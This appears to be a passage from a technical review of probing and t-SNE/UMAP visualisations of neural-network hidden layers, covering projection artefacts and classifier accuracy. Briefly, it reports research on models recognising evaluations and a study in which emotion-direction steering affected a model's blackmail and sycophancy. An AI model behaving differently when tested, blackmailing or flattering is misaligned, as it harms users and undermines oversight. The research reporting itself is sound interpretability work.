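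Such a simpler explanation fits Cheang and colleagues' plot of LLaMA-3-8B well, where baseless false answers form a separate cluster. They measured how well known each subject was by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. View counts, which require no access to the model, distinguished baseless answers from correct ones with a score of 0.87, not far below the best probe's 0.93. For false answers based on a misleading association, the score was 0.48, no better than guessing. Among the least-known subjects, 94% of the model's answers were baseless.

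The cluster seems to arise because, when the model has little information about a subject, its activations at the end of the question mainly reflect wording that many questions share. At layer 25, the average cosine similarity between baseless answers was about 0.5, compared with about 0.2 within each of the other groups. The cluster therefore probably marks questions about unfamiliar subjects, and a false answer about a famous person can appear among the correct ones.

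#### Test prompts and ordinary prompts

A similar problem affects research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examined probes that distinguish test prompts from ordinary requests. When the researchers rewrote ordinary requests in the format of a test, such as multiple choice, a standard probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. The probe had learned the format, and a plot coloured by the original labels could have shown excellent separation for the same reason.

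The researchers then trained a new probe on data in which format and purpose varied independently. The error rate on the rewritten requests fell to 7.2%, and the new probe recognised all the tests written in a casual style. So the layer did contain information about a prompt's purpose, but neither the original probe nor a plot of the original data could have established this.

### Information that is present but unused

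Even if a plot separates exactly the right property, the model may not use it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small example. The network in that paper adds three numbers i, j and k, and its hidden layer has three units:

h₁ = i + j, h₂ = i + j + k, h₃ = k

The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so the network returns h₂. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the hidden layer contains 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe can recover k exactly from h₃, and a plot of the layer coloured by k could show a clear pattern, but changing h₃ would leave the output at 9.

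Trained networks also retain information that does not help with their task. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared language models trained on ordinary data with models trained on control data, in which a linguistic property such as verb tense could not help them solve the task. Probes recovered the property about equally well from both. It may have been easy to read because the word representations given to the networks already contained it.

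A model cannot use information that its activations lack, so *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) describes readability as necessary but not sufficient for use. A property can be readable even when the plot looks mixed, because the information may lie in a direction that barely affects distances, as in the 768-activation example. Therefore, neither separated nor mixed colours can show whether the model uses a property.

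Researchers can test whether a model uses a property by changing the activations and observing the model's behaviour. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes the directions from which a linear probe can read the property and measures how the model's predictions change. Removing any directions may do some damage, so a control removes the same number of random directions. The probe's accuracy did not correlate with how much the property mattered to the task, according to the summary in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026).

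Another method, called steering, adds a direction to the activations instead of removing it. Choi and Weber treat this as a separate test from probing. When they added the emotion directions their probes had found, the emotional tone of the generated text shifted. They also cite Sofroniew and colleagues, who found that steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 along emotion directions affected behaviours such as blackmail and sycophancy. These results show that the models respond to such directions, which no plot could show. The results are weaker evidence that the models rely on these directions in normal operation, because steering can push activations further than ordinary inputs do.

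The choice of layer also affects what steering can show. Wen and colleagues moved final-layer activations from the average position for one digit towards the average for the next. Inputs near the boundary between the two digits changed their output after a small push, while those deep inside a group needed a larger one. This supports a link between a point's position and the model's output. But the model reads its digit directly from this layer, so moving an input from the "4" group towards the "5" group would make a 5 more likely however the model had calculated the sum. To show that the model uses the carry to compute the digit, Wen and colleagues would have to intervene in an earlier layer, before the model has computed the digit.

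## How the projection invents, exaggerates or hides clusters

A layer may contain real groups that match its classes, but readers see only a projection of them. Mathematicians have proved that t-SNE must show some clusters and that its plots can badly misrepresent how distinct clusters are. Almost all the evidence on UMAP comes from experiments.

### When t-SNE must show clusters

The positive theorems concern early exaggeration, the opening phase in which t-SNE multiplies every affinity by a factor α. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, start from inputs that already fall into clusters. Any two inputs in the same cluster of m inputs must have an affinity pᵢⱼ of at least 1/(10nm), where n is the total number of inputs. The theorem also needs a suitable α and a suitable step size h for the gradient descent, for example α ≈ n/10 and h ≈ 1. Each cluster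 then shrinks exponentially in the plot until its diameter is at most

c · h · (α Σⱼ pᵢⱼ + 1/n)

where c is a constant and the sum covers all inputs j outside i's cluster. If inputs in different clusters have almost no affinity for each other, this limit is small and every cluster becomes a tight clump. Two clumps could still land on the same spot, although Linderman and Steinerberger consider this extremely unlikely with random starting positions.

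In *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, Arora, Hu and Kothari prove that early exaggeration makes every cluster visible with high probability if the data meet two conditions. They call a cluster visible if any two of its points are at most half as far apart in the plot as either is from any point outside the cluster. The first condition is that squared distances within each cluster are close to a typical value b. The second is that squared distances between points in different clusters are at least (1 + γ log n)b, where n is the number of points and γ is small if the distances within each cluster are nearly equal.

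The condition is fairly mild for round Gaussian clusters. In d dimensions, the centres need to be about d^(1/4) apart, ignoring logarithmic factors, while each cluster has a radius of about √d. With 768 activations, the gap is about 5 and the radius about 28, so clusters can meet the condition even if they overlap heavily, though the logarithmic factors leave the exact threshold unclear. A random linear projection to the plane would need a gap on the order of √d.

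Real data may not meet the separation condition of Arora and colleagues. Bergam and colleagues cite experiments by Yang, Chen and Corander (2021) on real datasets that violated it. These datasets had good clusters, but t-SNE failed to show them even after reasonable tuning.

### What happens after early exaggeration

Both theorems describe the plot at the end of early exaggeration, mostly with an α that grows in proportion to the number of inputs. Standard software uses α = 12 and then runs hundreds of steps without exaggeration. Linderman and Steinerberger show that the standard settings meet their requirements up to roughly 20,000 inputs. When they plotted 10,000 handwritten digits with their own settings, essentially all the clustering happened during early exaggeration, and the later steps only rearranged the result.

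Li and Mossel (2026), in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, studied the layout with the lowest possible loss, which the later steps are meant to approach. If all inputs are equally far apart, this layout puts every point in the same place. This is because the affinities in the layer are all equal, and more than three points in the plane can have equal affinities only if they coincide. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost equally far apart, and Li and Mossel prove that the lowest-loss layout squeezes nearly all of them into a tiny disc. Their proof assumes one fixed Gaussian width for all inputs, whereas t-SNE normally adjusts the widths to the perplexity.

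To compare this with the positive theorems, Li and Mossel removed a thin band around the sphere's equator, leaving two separate caps. Arora and colleagues' result suggests that early exaggeration should show two clusters, while the layout with the lowest loss still squeezes all the points together. Li and Mossel's numerical examples mainly suggest that both happen. The caps separate within the tiny disc, but many points inside each cap sit next to points that were not close to them in the data. Plotting software enlarges the disc to fill the page, so a reader would see two clean clumps and no sign of the collapse.

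In the same examples, the plot changed considerably after early exaggeration. Li and Mossel therefore do not rule out that the later steps sometimes undo a separation that the theorems guarantee.

### Why the converse fails

The positive theorems give conditions on the data under which the plot will show its clusters. A reader of a hidden-layer plot makes the reverse inference, that clusters in the plot reflect well-separated clusters in the data. To justify that inference, one would have to show that data without such clusters cannot produce the same plot.

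Linderman and Steinerberger come closest to ruling out invented clusters, arguing that for suitable settings the plot cannot show more clumps than there are clusters in the data. But they assume that the data consist of clusters, which is often what the reader wants to find out. Verma's *Perils of Using t-SNE (and friends)* describes the existing guarantees as results on true positives and notes that theory had long neglected false positives, meaning plots that show clusters the data do not have.

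Bergam and colleagues filled part of this gap using the fact that the ratio of two affinities depends only on the difference between the squared distances. Adding a constant to every squared distance therefore leaves the ratio unchanged. The table shows the effect of adding 100 to squared distances of 1, 4 and 9, with a Gaussian width of 1.

| Squared distance | Gaussian value | Affinity | Squared distance plus 100 | Gaussian value | Affinity |
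|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.81 | 101 | 0.607 × e⁻⁵⁰ | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.135 | 0.18 | 104 | 0.135 × e⁻⁵⁰ | 0.18 |
| 9 | 0.011 | 0.01 | 109 | 0.011 × e⁻⁵⁰ | 0.01 |

The factor e⁻⁵⁰ appears in every row and cancels when we divide by the total. The farthest neighbour was originally three times as far away as the nearest. It is now only about 4% farther (10.44 compared with 10.05), but t-SNE computes exactly the same affinities. The perplexity is also unchanged, so t-SNE chooses the same width.

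Data with these larger distances always exist. Adding one new coordinate per input, equal to √(C/2) for that input and zero for all others, increases every squared distance between inputs by exactly C and leaves the original coordinates unchanged.

### A perfect plot of weak clusters

Suppose a layer places half the inputs at one point and the other half at a point one unit away. The silhouette score is 1, the maximum. Adding 100 to every squared distance makes the distance 10 within each group and 10.05 between the groups. The silhouette score falls to (10.05 − 10) / 10.05, or about 0.005, which normally indicates groups with almost no separation. Both datasets have the same best t-SNE plot, which has a silhouette score of 1.

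Bergam and colleagues prove that for any dataset and any fraction ε between 0 and 1, there is another dataset with ε times its silhouette score and exactly the same possible t-SNE plots. Similar results hold for two other measures of cluster strength. So a silhouette score computed on a plot, like the 0.34 in *PhotonIDs*, puts no useful lower limit on how strongly the groups separate in the layer.

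They also built such an "impostor" for measurements of 2,638 blood cells, with 50 numbers per cell, by shrinking the differences between squared distances until the distances were all almost equal. The t-SNE plots of the real and impostor data were hard to tell apart, although tables of the distances before projection showed much weaker clusters in the impostor.

Many researchers run PCA on their data before t-SNE. This breaks the exact equality because PCA discards some of the added coordinates. In tests on 1,000 points from two Gaussian clusters, Bergam and colleagues still found datasets with similar plots and very different silhouette scores.

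The same property makes t-SNE unstable when all distances are nearly equal. Any plot that t-SNE can produce also comes from a dataset in which every squared distance is within, say, 1% of 1. We can find this dataset by adding a large constant to the original squared distances and rescaling. Two plots of the same number of points, however different, can therefore come from datasets with nearly identical distances. Bergam and colleagues demonstrated this by making tiny changes to the distances between 200 equidistant points, which produced a series of very different plots.

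Trained layers with many activations can come fairly close to this situation. In the example of a 768-activation layer with one useful direction, the average squared distance was only about 2% larger between classes than within a class. However, the perturbations in the theorem are carefully chosen, and random changes of the same size would rarely produce a particular picture. The theorem therefore shows that very different plots are possible, but not how often they arise.

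Ignoring a shared constant can also be useful. Irrelevant activations that vary independently add roughly the same amount to every squared distance, and t-SNE discounts that amount, which Bergam and colleagues acknowledge may help to filter out noise. They plotted two Gaussian clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, and the plot looked much the same throughout, even though the distances became more nearly equal as the number of dimensions grew. t-SNE doesn't discount the random variation around the shared amount, so this variation can still change which inputs are neighbours, as in the 768-activation example.

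### What the theorem leaves intact

Adding a constant to all squared distances, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change their order. Each input in an impostor dataset therefore has the same neighbours, in the same order, as in the original, so a k-nearest-neighbour classifier makes the same predictions on both datasets. In the two-group example, its accuracy stays at 100% while the silhouette score drops from 1 to 0.005.

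Linear separation is also preserved, because the enlarged data keeps the original coordinates and any weighted sum that separated the classes still does. If "good" means that a simple classifier can read the class from the layer, the impostor is as good as the original on these inputs, and the clean plot gives the right impression.

The theorem does mean that a t-SNE plot can't show how strongly the classes separate. Two networks can have equally clean plots even if one has wide gaps between classes and the other barely distinguishes them. This difference can matter in practice. In the two-group example, random 1% errors in the distances could scramble the order of neighbours in the impostor, where the distances are 10 and 10.05, but not in the original. The theorem also removes one reason to prefer a network whose clumps lie further apart, because t-SNE may have added the extra space.

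Inventing clusters is a different failure from exaggerating weak ones. *On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which t-SNE generated clusters that were not in the data. Such clusters would match the class colours only by chance, so they are more likely to mislead a researcher who is looking for structure without labels. For example, the researcher might take two clumps within one class as evidence that the network separates two subtypes.

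### One added point can hide two clusters

Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions. t-SNE showed both clusters clearly. They then added a single point at the mean of the data, and the two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot. PCA showed both clusters with or without the extra point.

This works because the centre of a high-dimensional cloud is unusually close to all the other points. Two random points both vary independently in all 2,000 coordinates, but the centre does not vary, so its squared distance to a typical point is only about half the squared distance between two typical points. The centre therefore becomes the nearest neighbour of most of the data.

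For a rough estimate of the effect on the affinities, suppose an input's other 399 neighbours are about equally distant and the perplexity is 30. To reach that perplexity, t-SNE must choose a width that gives the added point about 55% of the input's affinity and spreads the rest over the other 399 points. Without the added point, t-SNE would choose a much narrower width, which would favour the slightly closer points in the input's own cluster. The added point therefore attracts both clusters and weakens the signal that separates them.

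The effect persisted with 1,000 and 5,000 points. Bergam and colleagues prove an extreme version for a perplexity of 1. Adding one point gives t-SNE exactly the same problem to solve for equidistant data as for two-cluster data with a silhouette score of about 0.42.

The test closest to a hidden-layer plot used lists of 1,024 numbers that the language model RoBERTa produced for 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. The researchers added 220 artificial points, each an average of a broad cluster centre and ten random articles, to link the topics. Adding these points, about 10% of the original number, could halve the articles' silhouette score in the t-SNE plot, even though RoBERTa's numbers for the articles had not changed.

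Bergam and colleagues designed the added points to damage the plot, so their test does not show how often such points occur in ordinary data. An input whose activations are near the layer's average, perhaps a blank image, might have a similar effect. But the test does show that a few other inputs in the sample can mix the classes in a plot even if the layer separates them well.

### Outliers move towards the crowd

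Adding 1,100 distant outliers, about half as many as there were articles, to the same set of news articles did not noticeably damage the clusters in the t-SNE plot. The outliers appeared in the plot, but it did not show that they were far from everything else.

Bergam and colleagues proved a limit on how isolated any point can look in a large t-SNE plot. They divide the gap between an outlier and all other points by the largest distance among those other points, or by one if that distance is less than one. In the plot, this ratio cannot exceed about 3.3, even if it is a million in the data. t-SNE gives every input a minimum share of affinity, so a point that drifts too far from the others is pulled back towards them. In practice, the plotted ratio seldom exceeded 0.2, and some outliers ended up among the other points.

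In a sample of 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA separated most of the frauds from the ordinary transactions, while t-SNE mixed them together. t-SNE could also hide inputs that are unlike a network's training data. Wurst and colleagues detected unfamiliar road layouts directly from a layer's activations, but a t-SNE plot of the same layer could place such layouts at the edge of a familiar class.

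### Which results extend to UMAP

Verma notes that no comparable theorems exist for UMAP. When Bergam and colleagues ran UMAP on the blood cells and their impostor, the clusters looked much the same but their positions changed, so UMAP is only approximately unaffected by an added constant.

The formula for UMAP's link weights explains both the similarity and the difference. UMAP subtracts the nearest neighbour's distance from each distance, but the theorem adds its constant to squared distances, so the subtraction doesn't cancel the constant exactly. For neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3, adding 100 to the squared distances changes the link weights from 1, 0.41 and 0.17 to 1, 0.46 and 0.13. The neighbours stay the same, and Damrich and Hamprecht's experiment with inverted weights suggests that UMAP's plots depend mostly on which inputs are neighbours.

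UMAP was also highly unstable on nearly equidistant points. Adding a single point disrupted the plot less than it did in t-SNE, but adding several could change the shapes of the clusters considerably. UMAP hid distant outliers as well, often placing them deep inside a cluster, whereas t-SNE tended to leave them at the edge.

Draganov and Dohn give simpler examples in which the data changes but the UMAP plot barely does. They started with points on a flat sheet in three dimensions. In one test they added a line of points sticking out of the sheet, and in another they moved the sheet's points at right angles to it by random amounts, a few of them very large. The UMAP plot stayed much the same in both tests. PCA and Isomap, an older method that measures distances along the neighbour graph, reflected both changes.

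They then used a "Swiss roll", a sheet rolled into a spiral, and added 10 or 20 points on its surface, which left its shape unchanged. The PCA and Isomap plots stayed the same, but the UMAP plots differed substantially. Some of that difference may have come from UMAP's random choices rather than from the added points themselves, since adding a point also changes the sequence of random draws. Either way, two UMAP plots can look different even when the shapes in the data are the same.

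### Perplexity and the number of neighbours

Perplexity in t-SNE and the number of neighbours in UMAP affect which neighbourhoods the algorithm tries to preserve, before optimisation starts. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *LambdaLens* that when a cluster splits after a change of settings, the first thing to check is whether the neighbourhoods have changed or the optimiser has only rearranged them.

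A t-SNE layout depends heavily on perplexity. At a perplexity of 1, t-SNE assigns all of an input's affinity to its nearest neighbour. With n inputs and a perplexity of n − 1 or more, it spreads each input's affinity evenly over all the others, so the affinities contain no information about the layer. Li and Mossel prove that the layout with the lowest loss then has all points in the same place. Practical values lie between these extremes, and a small sample reaches the upper one at a lower perplexity.

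Wang and colleagues studied a version of t-SNE that takes a network of links as input, and measured the effect of a related setting that controls how evenly each point's affinity spreads over its neighbours. They tried 16 values on six datasets, keeping the starting positions, seed and optimiser settings the same. As the value rose, the points kept moving on some datasets, soon settled on others, and hardly moved on one collection of medical papers. A setting like this may therefore matter much more for one layer than for another.

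### Starting positions and random seeds

The random seed fixes the algorithm's random choices, including any random starting positions. Wang and colleagues found that random starting positions alone typically moved a point by roughly 17–27% of the plot's overall spread from one seed to another, measured after aligning the two plots as closely as possible.

Clusters may stay intact even when their positions change between runs. *Optimal Transport Meets t-SNE* (2026) tested five variants of t-SNE designed to remove differences between batches of laboratory data. With random starting positions, the main groups of cells remained recognisable across three seeds, but their relative positions changed. Starting positions from PCA or from the neighbour graph each gave the same layout every time. Averaged over seven datasets, the choice of starting positions changed the silhouette score by at most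 about 0.0065.

Starting positions can do more damage to continuous shapes. Linderman and Steinerberger ran standard t-SNE on points that lay along a simple line in three dimensions. From random starting positions, early exaggeration pulled the line into a tangle that the later steps could not undo. With their own settings for early exaggeration, t-SNE recovered the line. If a layer orders inputs along a gradual scale, such as sentence complexity, its plot could be tangled in the same way.

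Even a fixed seed does not always make a plot reproducible. *ibUMAP* (2026) compared repeated runs of several UMAP programs with the same seed. Most programs gave identical files each time, but with cuML, which runs on graphics processors, the first run differed from the others on one of 71 datasets.

*Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) measured how much UMAP layouts vary between runs on 31 datasets, using the default settings and 1,000 runs for each of the smaller datasets. Some layouts hardly changed, while others changed a great deal. On a set of circles in three dimensions, even the number of visible clusters and outliers changed, so two researchers with the same data and settings could count different numbers of clusters.

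But stability is not evidence that a pattern is real. The same experiments included points from a single three-dimensional Gaussian, which has no separate clusters. UMAP gave almost the same picture every time, with dense and sparse patches that were not in the distribution. Each point's median position over 1,000 aligned runs was nearly identical to its position in a single run. Repeating the algorithm shows how much its random choices matter, but every run uses the same sample and can reproduce the same chance patterns in it.

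The researchers therefore added random noise to the data before each run and then took the median. Noise of 1% or 5% reduced the false patches without much effect on most measures of plot quality. Adding more noise, or leaving out many of the points, blurred local detail but often preserved the overall arrangement better. They tested datasets rather than pairs of networks, so it is unclear how often taking the median would change which network is judged better.

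Variation between runs also lets researchers choose which plot to show, even unintentionally. Someone who tries five seeds at each of three perplexities has 15 plots of the same layer and may publish the tidiest. Readers can rarely tell, because few papers report their settings and seed.

### The limits of any flat picture

Better settings cannot remove every error, because some patterns of neighbours do not fit in a plane. Suppose a faithful plot must place neighbours less than some distance r apart and all other pairs at least r apart. No such plot exists if one input has six neighbours that are not neighbours of one another, because at most five points in a plane can lie closer than r to a given point while staying at least r from each other. The mean of a high-dimensional cloud can be a neighbour of hundreds of inputs that are not neighbours of one another, as in the experiment with the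 added point.

Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, prove a limit that applies to every projection method. For almost all possible patterns of neighbours among n inputs, the number of dimensions needed to preserve those neighbours must grow roughly in proportion to log n, even if the plot may place some non-neighbours closer than some neighbours. If each input has the same small number of neighbours, as in a typical neighbour graph, the number of dimensions needed grows only slightly more slowly.

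These bounds are weaker than they sound for plots of ordinary size. For 10,000 inputs with 15 neighbours each, and no overlap between neighbours and non-neighbours, the formula gives a minimum dimension of about 1.6. Snoeck and colleagues count a plane as three-dimensional, so the formula rules out a flat plot only above about 20 million inputs. A separate bound for ordinary Euclidean space is far stricter, requiring more than 66 dimensions for most patterns of neighbours among 1,000 inputs. But in most of those patterns about half of all pairs are neighbours, unlike in UMAP's graphs.

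Li and Mossel prove a related result for points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, where almost all pairs are far apart. If a plot spreads 10,000 such points over a disc, neighbours are typically about 2% of the disc's radius apart. Nearly every point therefore has a close neighbour in the plot that was not close in the data, whichever method produced the layout.

These results are consistent with the positive theorems, which concern whole clusters. Snoeck and colleagues prove that even data with pronounced clusters can have neighbour relations that take many dimensions to represent. A plot can therefore show the right ten groups and still give many inputs the wrong neighbours within those groups.

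## Whether visible separation tracks classifier performance

Theorems and constructed examples show that a projection can mislead, but not how often this happens in practice. Several studies have compared class separation in plots of real data with classifier accuracy, and most found that the two rise together.

### Classifiers trained on the plotted features

In *Projections as Visual Aids for Classification System Design*, Rauber, Falcão and Telea (2017) tested whether a t-SNE plot can predict how well a classifier will work before it is trained. Their four datasets contained synthetic or hand-designed features, not hidden-layer activations. They held back a third of each dataset for testing, plotted the training and test parts separately, and scored each plot by its neighbourhood hit with k = 6. They then trained three types of classifier on the original features: k-nearest neighbours,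 random forests, which combine many decision trees, and support vector machines (SVMs), which separate classes with a boundary that has a wide margin on either side.

They also altered each dataset, by dropping features or removing a class, and repeated the procedure.

| Data | Neighbourhood hit, test plot | k-nearest-neighbour accuracy | Highest reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madelon (synthetic), 500 features | 51.0% | 54.9% | 66.2% |
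| Madelon, 20 features | 74.2% | 88.6% | 88.9% |
| Skin lesions, 369 features | 62.4% | 73.7% | 77.7% |
| Skin lesions, 20 features | 62.6% | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| Photographs, 150 features | 82.7% | – | 91.8% |
| Photographs, 10 features | 22.2% | – | 34.6% |
| Parasites and impurities | 68.5% | 82.3% | 92.7% |
| Parasites only | 82.3% | 89.5% | 94.6% |

The six rows with a k-nearest-neighbour result fall in the same order whether they are sorted by that accuracy or by neighbourhood hit. A close match is expected because both measures depend on the classes of nearby points. The classifier uses neighbours in the full feature space, while neighbourhood hit uses neighbours in the plot, and t-SNE is designed to keep neighbours together. The accuracy of the other classifiers matched the plots less closely.

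The Madelon dataset has two equally common classes, and only 20 of its 500 features carry information about them. With all 500 features, the plot separated the classes no better than chance, and two of the three classifiers did little better than guessing. When Rauber and colleagues kept only the 20 features that best separated the classes in the training data, the separation in the plot and the performance of all three classifiers improved sharply.

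The photographs show ten subjects, such as buses, beaches and dinosaurs. The researchers deliberately kept ten features that single out the dinosaurs. The other nine classes then merged in the plot, and accuracy across all ten classes fell to 34.6%. The dinosaurs stayed separate, and a classifier could tell them from everything else with 99.7% accuracy, so the plot correctly showed which class would be easy to classify. In the original photograph data, many of the classifier's errors also lay in the one region of the plot where several colours mixed.

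For the skin lesions, feature selection raised the neighbourhood hit of the training plot from 64.9% to 72.4%, but the test plot hardly changed and the highest accuracy stayed the same. Someone who looked only at the training plot would have expected accuracy to improve.

The parasite images are the main exception. Impurities, specks that resemble parasites, were scattered over almost the whole plot, yet an SVM classified 92.7% of the test images correctly. Removing the impurities made the plot much cleaner but raised the SVM's accuracy by only about two percentage points. The plot's scores understate how much it changed, because impurities made up almost 60% of the images, and a random plot would score about 40% with them and 25% without them.

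Rauber and colleagues also constructed an extreme case, with two classes on parallel ten-dimensional planes very close together. A linear SVM was 100% accurate, but k-nearest neighbours scored 51.2% and the plot showed no separation. As in the example of the 768-activation layer, the direction that separated the classes contributed too little to the distances between points for the plot to show it.

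Good separation in a test plot therefore went with good accuracy in every case presented, but poor separation went with anything from near-guessing to 92.7% accuracy on the four datasets, and with 100% in the constructed case. Four datasets, chosen partly to illustrate different kinds of feedback, cannot establish how reliably good separation indicates good accuracy. The classifiers also learned directly from the plotted features, as a probe learns from a layer. The results support the claim that a cleanly separated layer is easy to classify from, but they do not test whether a network's own later layers use that separation.

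### Classifiers that learn from the plot

If a plot preserves enough class information, its coordinates should be usable for classification. *Visualizing histopathologic deep learning classification and anomaly detection* tested this with a network trained on microscope images of tissue. The researchers diagnosed 180 cases twice, once from the network's probability scores and once from where each slide's image tiles fell among the tissue classes in a t-SNE plot. The plot gave the right diagnosis in 68% of cases and a wrong one in 4%, and left the rest undecided. The probability scores were right in 84% and wrong in 16%. Where the plot yielded a single diagnosis, it scored 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

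These results are strong for two coordinates. But the plot-based method could leave cases unclassified, which removed many of the hard ones, and a cut-off on the probability scores might have had a similar effect. The lower error rate is therefore not evidence that the plot contains more information than the layer.

Benato, Falcão and Telea (2023), in *Linking data separation, visual separation, and classifier performance using pseudo-labeling*, examined how separation in a layer relates to separation in its plot and to classifier performance. They used five datasets of microscope images of parasites: larvae with impurities, eggs with and without impurities, and cysts with and without impurities. In each dataset, they used the labels of only 1% of the images, treated 69% as unlabelled and kept 30% for testing. The dataset of eggs without impurities had just 17 labelled images.

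They first trained a network by contrastive learning in three ways. SimCLR uses no labels and trains the network to give similar activations to two altered copies of the same image. SupCon uses labels to train the network to give similar activations to images of the same class, and they applied it only to the labelled 1%. The third way was SimCLR followed by SupCon. They then used t-SNE to project the network's 512 activations onto a plane.

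An algorithm called OPFSemi spread the few known labels across this plane. It connects every pair of points and compares paths by the length of their longest step. Each unlabelled point receives the label of the labelled point it can reach by the path whose longest step is shortest. Labels therefore spread easily within a dense group but seldom cross a gap. The researchers then trained a second network, VGG-16, on the images with known labels and those with spread labels. As a baseline, they trained VGG-16 on the labelled 1% alone.

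They measured agreement with the true labels by Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed share of correct labels and pₑ the share expected by chance. A value of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The table shows the best of the three training methods for each dataset, using networks that started from ImageNet weights.

| Images | Labels spread in the plot | VGG-16, 1% of labels | VGG-16, with spread labels |
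|---|---|---|---|
| Eggs, no impurities | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Larvae with impurities | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Eggs with impurities | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Cysts, no impurities | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Cysts with impurities | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.57 |

When the plots had clear groups, the spread labels were mostly right and VGG-16 improved greatly. The spread labels made VGG-16 worse when impurities were mixed in with the eggs or cysts. Benato and colleagues conclude that separation in the layer leads to separation in the plot, which leads to high classifier performance.

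Part of that link comes from the procedure itself. Of every 70 images used to train the final VGG-16, 69 had labels taken from the plot. If those labels were wrong, the network learned the wrong answers, however easy the images were to classify. The baseline VGG-16 never used the plot, and its results are almost unrelated to the plot scores (the rank correlation between the second and third columns is 0.1 across the five datasets). The baseline did better on cysts with impurities than on cysts without them, although the plots with impurities were more mixed. But it also had more labelled images of cysts with impurities to learn from (95 against 38), so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of visible separation either.

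The study measured visual separation by the success of the label spreading and did not ask people to judge the plots. This measure suits an automatic procedure but may differ from what a viewer would notice. For example, a class that forms three separate clumps looks well separated, but if only one clump contains a labelled image, the other two may receive the wrong label.

The tables also allow a comparison between SimCLR and SupCon, which is closer to choosing between networks. Benato and colleagues trained a linear SVM on the 512 activations from each method, again with 1% of the labels. On eggs without impurities, SimCLR had the better SVM score (0.88 against 0.75), but SupCon had the better plot score (0.94 against 0.76). Across five datasets and two kinds of starting weights, the method with the better SVM score had the worse plot score in nine of the ten comparisons.

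This evidence against the plots is weaker than it sounds, because an SVM with 17 labelled examples measures a layer only roughly and some of the differences are tiny. The SVM scores also come from test images, whereas the plot scores come from unlabelled training images that SimCLR had already seen. Still, the results don't support the idea that the better-looking of two plots comes from the layer with the better linear separation.

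The researchers point out that their first study covered only one projection method, and showed only that performance is high when separation is high in both the layer and the plot. *Linking Data Separation, Visual Separation, Classifier Performance Using Multidimensional Projections* (Benato, Falcão and Telea, 2024) therefore repeated the procedure with ten methods, including t-SNE, UMAP and PCA. The methods fell into two groups. In one, separation in the plot tracked both separation in the layer and the accuracy of the final classifier. In the other, the plots were poorly separated whatever the layer was like. A poorly separated plot may therefore result from the projection method, which is another reason why it supports no firm conclusion. As in the first study, the final classifiers learned from labels made in the plot, so the relationship between separation in the plot and accuracy is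 partly built in.

### Different datasets and competing networks

Some of the evidence for these plots compares networks trained on different datasets. In *Pushing the Limits of Capsule Networks*, Nair, Doshi and Keselj (2017) trained capsule networks on four image datasets and made a t-SNE plot for each. A capsule network represents each class by a vector and predicts the class whose vector is longest. The code they used turned out to differ from the published design. The MNIST plot had ten nearly perfect groups, and the network's accuracy was 99.5%. The plots for Fashion-MNIST and SVHN were less tidy, and the networks' accuracies were 89.8% and 91.1%. The CIFAR-10 plot was the most disordered, and that network's accuracy was 68.5%. Nair and colleagues write that disorder "appears correlated" with accuracy.

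Visible separation probably does correlate with accuracy, but the difficulty of the images can explain the correlation. Handwritten digits are easy to separate even in an untrained network, and small colour photographs are hard for any network, so a plot can reflect the dataset more than the network. Nair and colleagues also trained a conventional network, which was less accurate on all four collections, but they did not plot its activations. Doing so could have shown whether the less accurate network also had the messier plot on the same data.

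A researcher selecting a model needs to compare networks trained on the same data, which is much harder than comparing them across datasets. Suppose a reader can estimate a network's accuracy from its plot with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is five percentage points. For the four capsule networks, whose accuracies range from 68.5% to 99.5%, the estimates would have a correlation of about 0.9 with the true accuracies. But if two networks trained on the same data differed by two points, the reader would prefer the better one only about 61% of the time. If they differed by ten points, this would rise to 92%. Estimates from plots can therefore correlate strongly with accuracy across datasets and still be nearly useless for choosing between similar networks.

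There is little evidence from networks trained on the same data, and it fits this pattern. Rauber and his co-workers plotted hidden layers from two SVHN networks, and the network with the cleaner plot was 16 points more accurate. For Wurst and colleagues' road layouts, the plots showed some differences between networks but not another. In Draganov and Dohn's MNIST comparison, about half of the viewers missed a gap of at least 18 points.

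*Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks* (2019) introduces M-PHATE, which plots a network's hidden units instead of its inputs. Each unit appears as one point per pass through the training data, so it leaves a trail as it learns. The researchers trained eight versions of a network on MNIST, two of them with random labels or random pixels, and measured how far the points spread out in each plot. This spread had a rank correlation of −0.98 with the gap between the loss on new data and the loss on training data, which is large when a network has memorised its examples. In the networks that memorised most, the units responded in much the same way and the points had little spread.

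This result for eight networks is striking, but it does not carry over to class-coloured plots. The points are units, so there are no classes to separate, and the finding depends on a computed spread. *Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks* also compares M-PHATE with standard t-SNE on the same units. During training, changes in the M-PHATE plot followed changes in the loss fairly closely (a rank correlation of 0.81), but changes in the t-SNE plot did not (−0.04).

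### The case against judging class separation

Jeon and colleagues, who reviewed 136 visual-analytics papers, reach a much less favourable conclusion than Benato and colleagues. They sort the uses of projections into seven tasks and rate t-SNE and UMAP as suitable for identifying neighbours, outliers and clusters, but not for comparing distances between points, distances between clusters, cluster densities or the separability of classes. For those four tasks they recommend PCA or multidimensional scaling, an older method that tries to preserve all pairwise distances.

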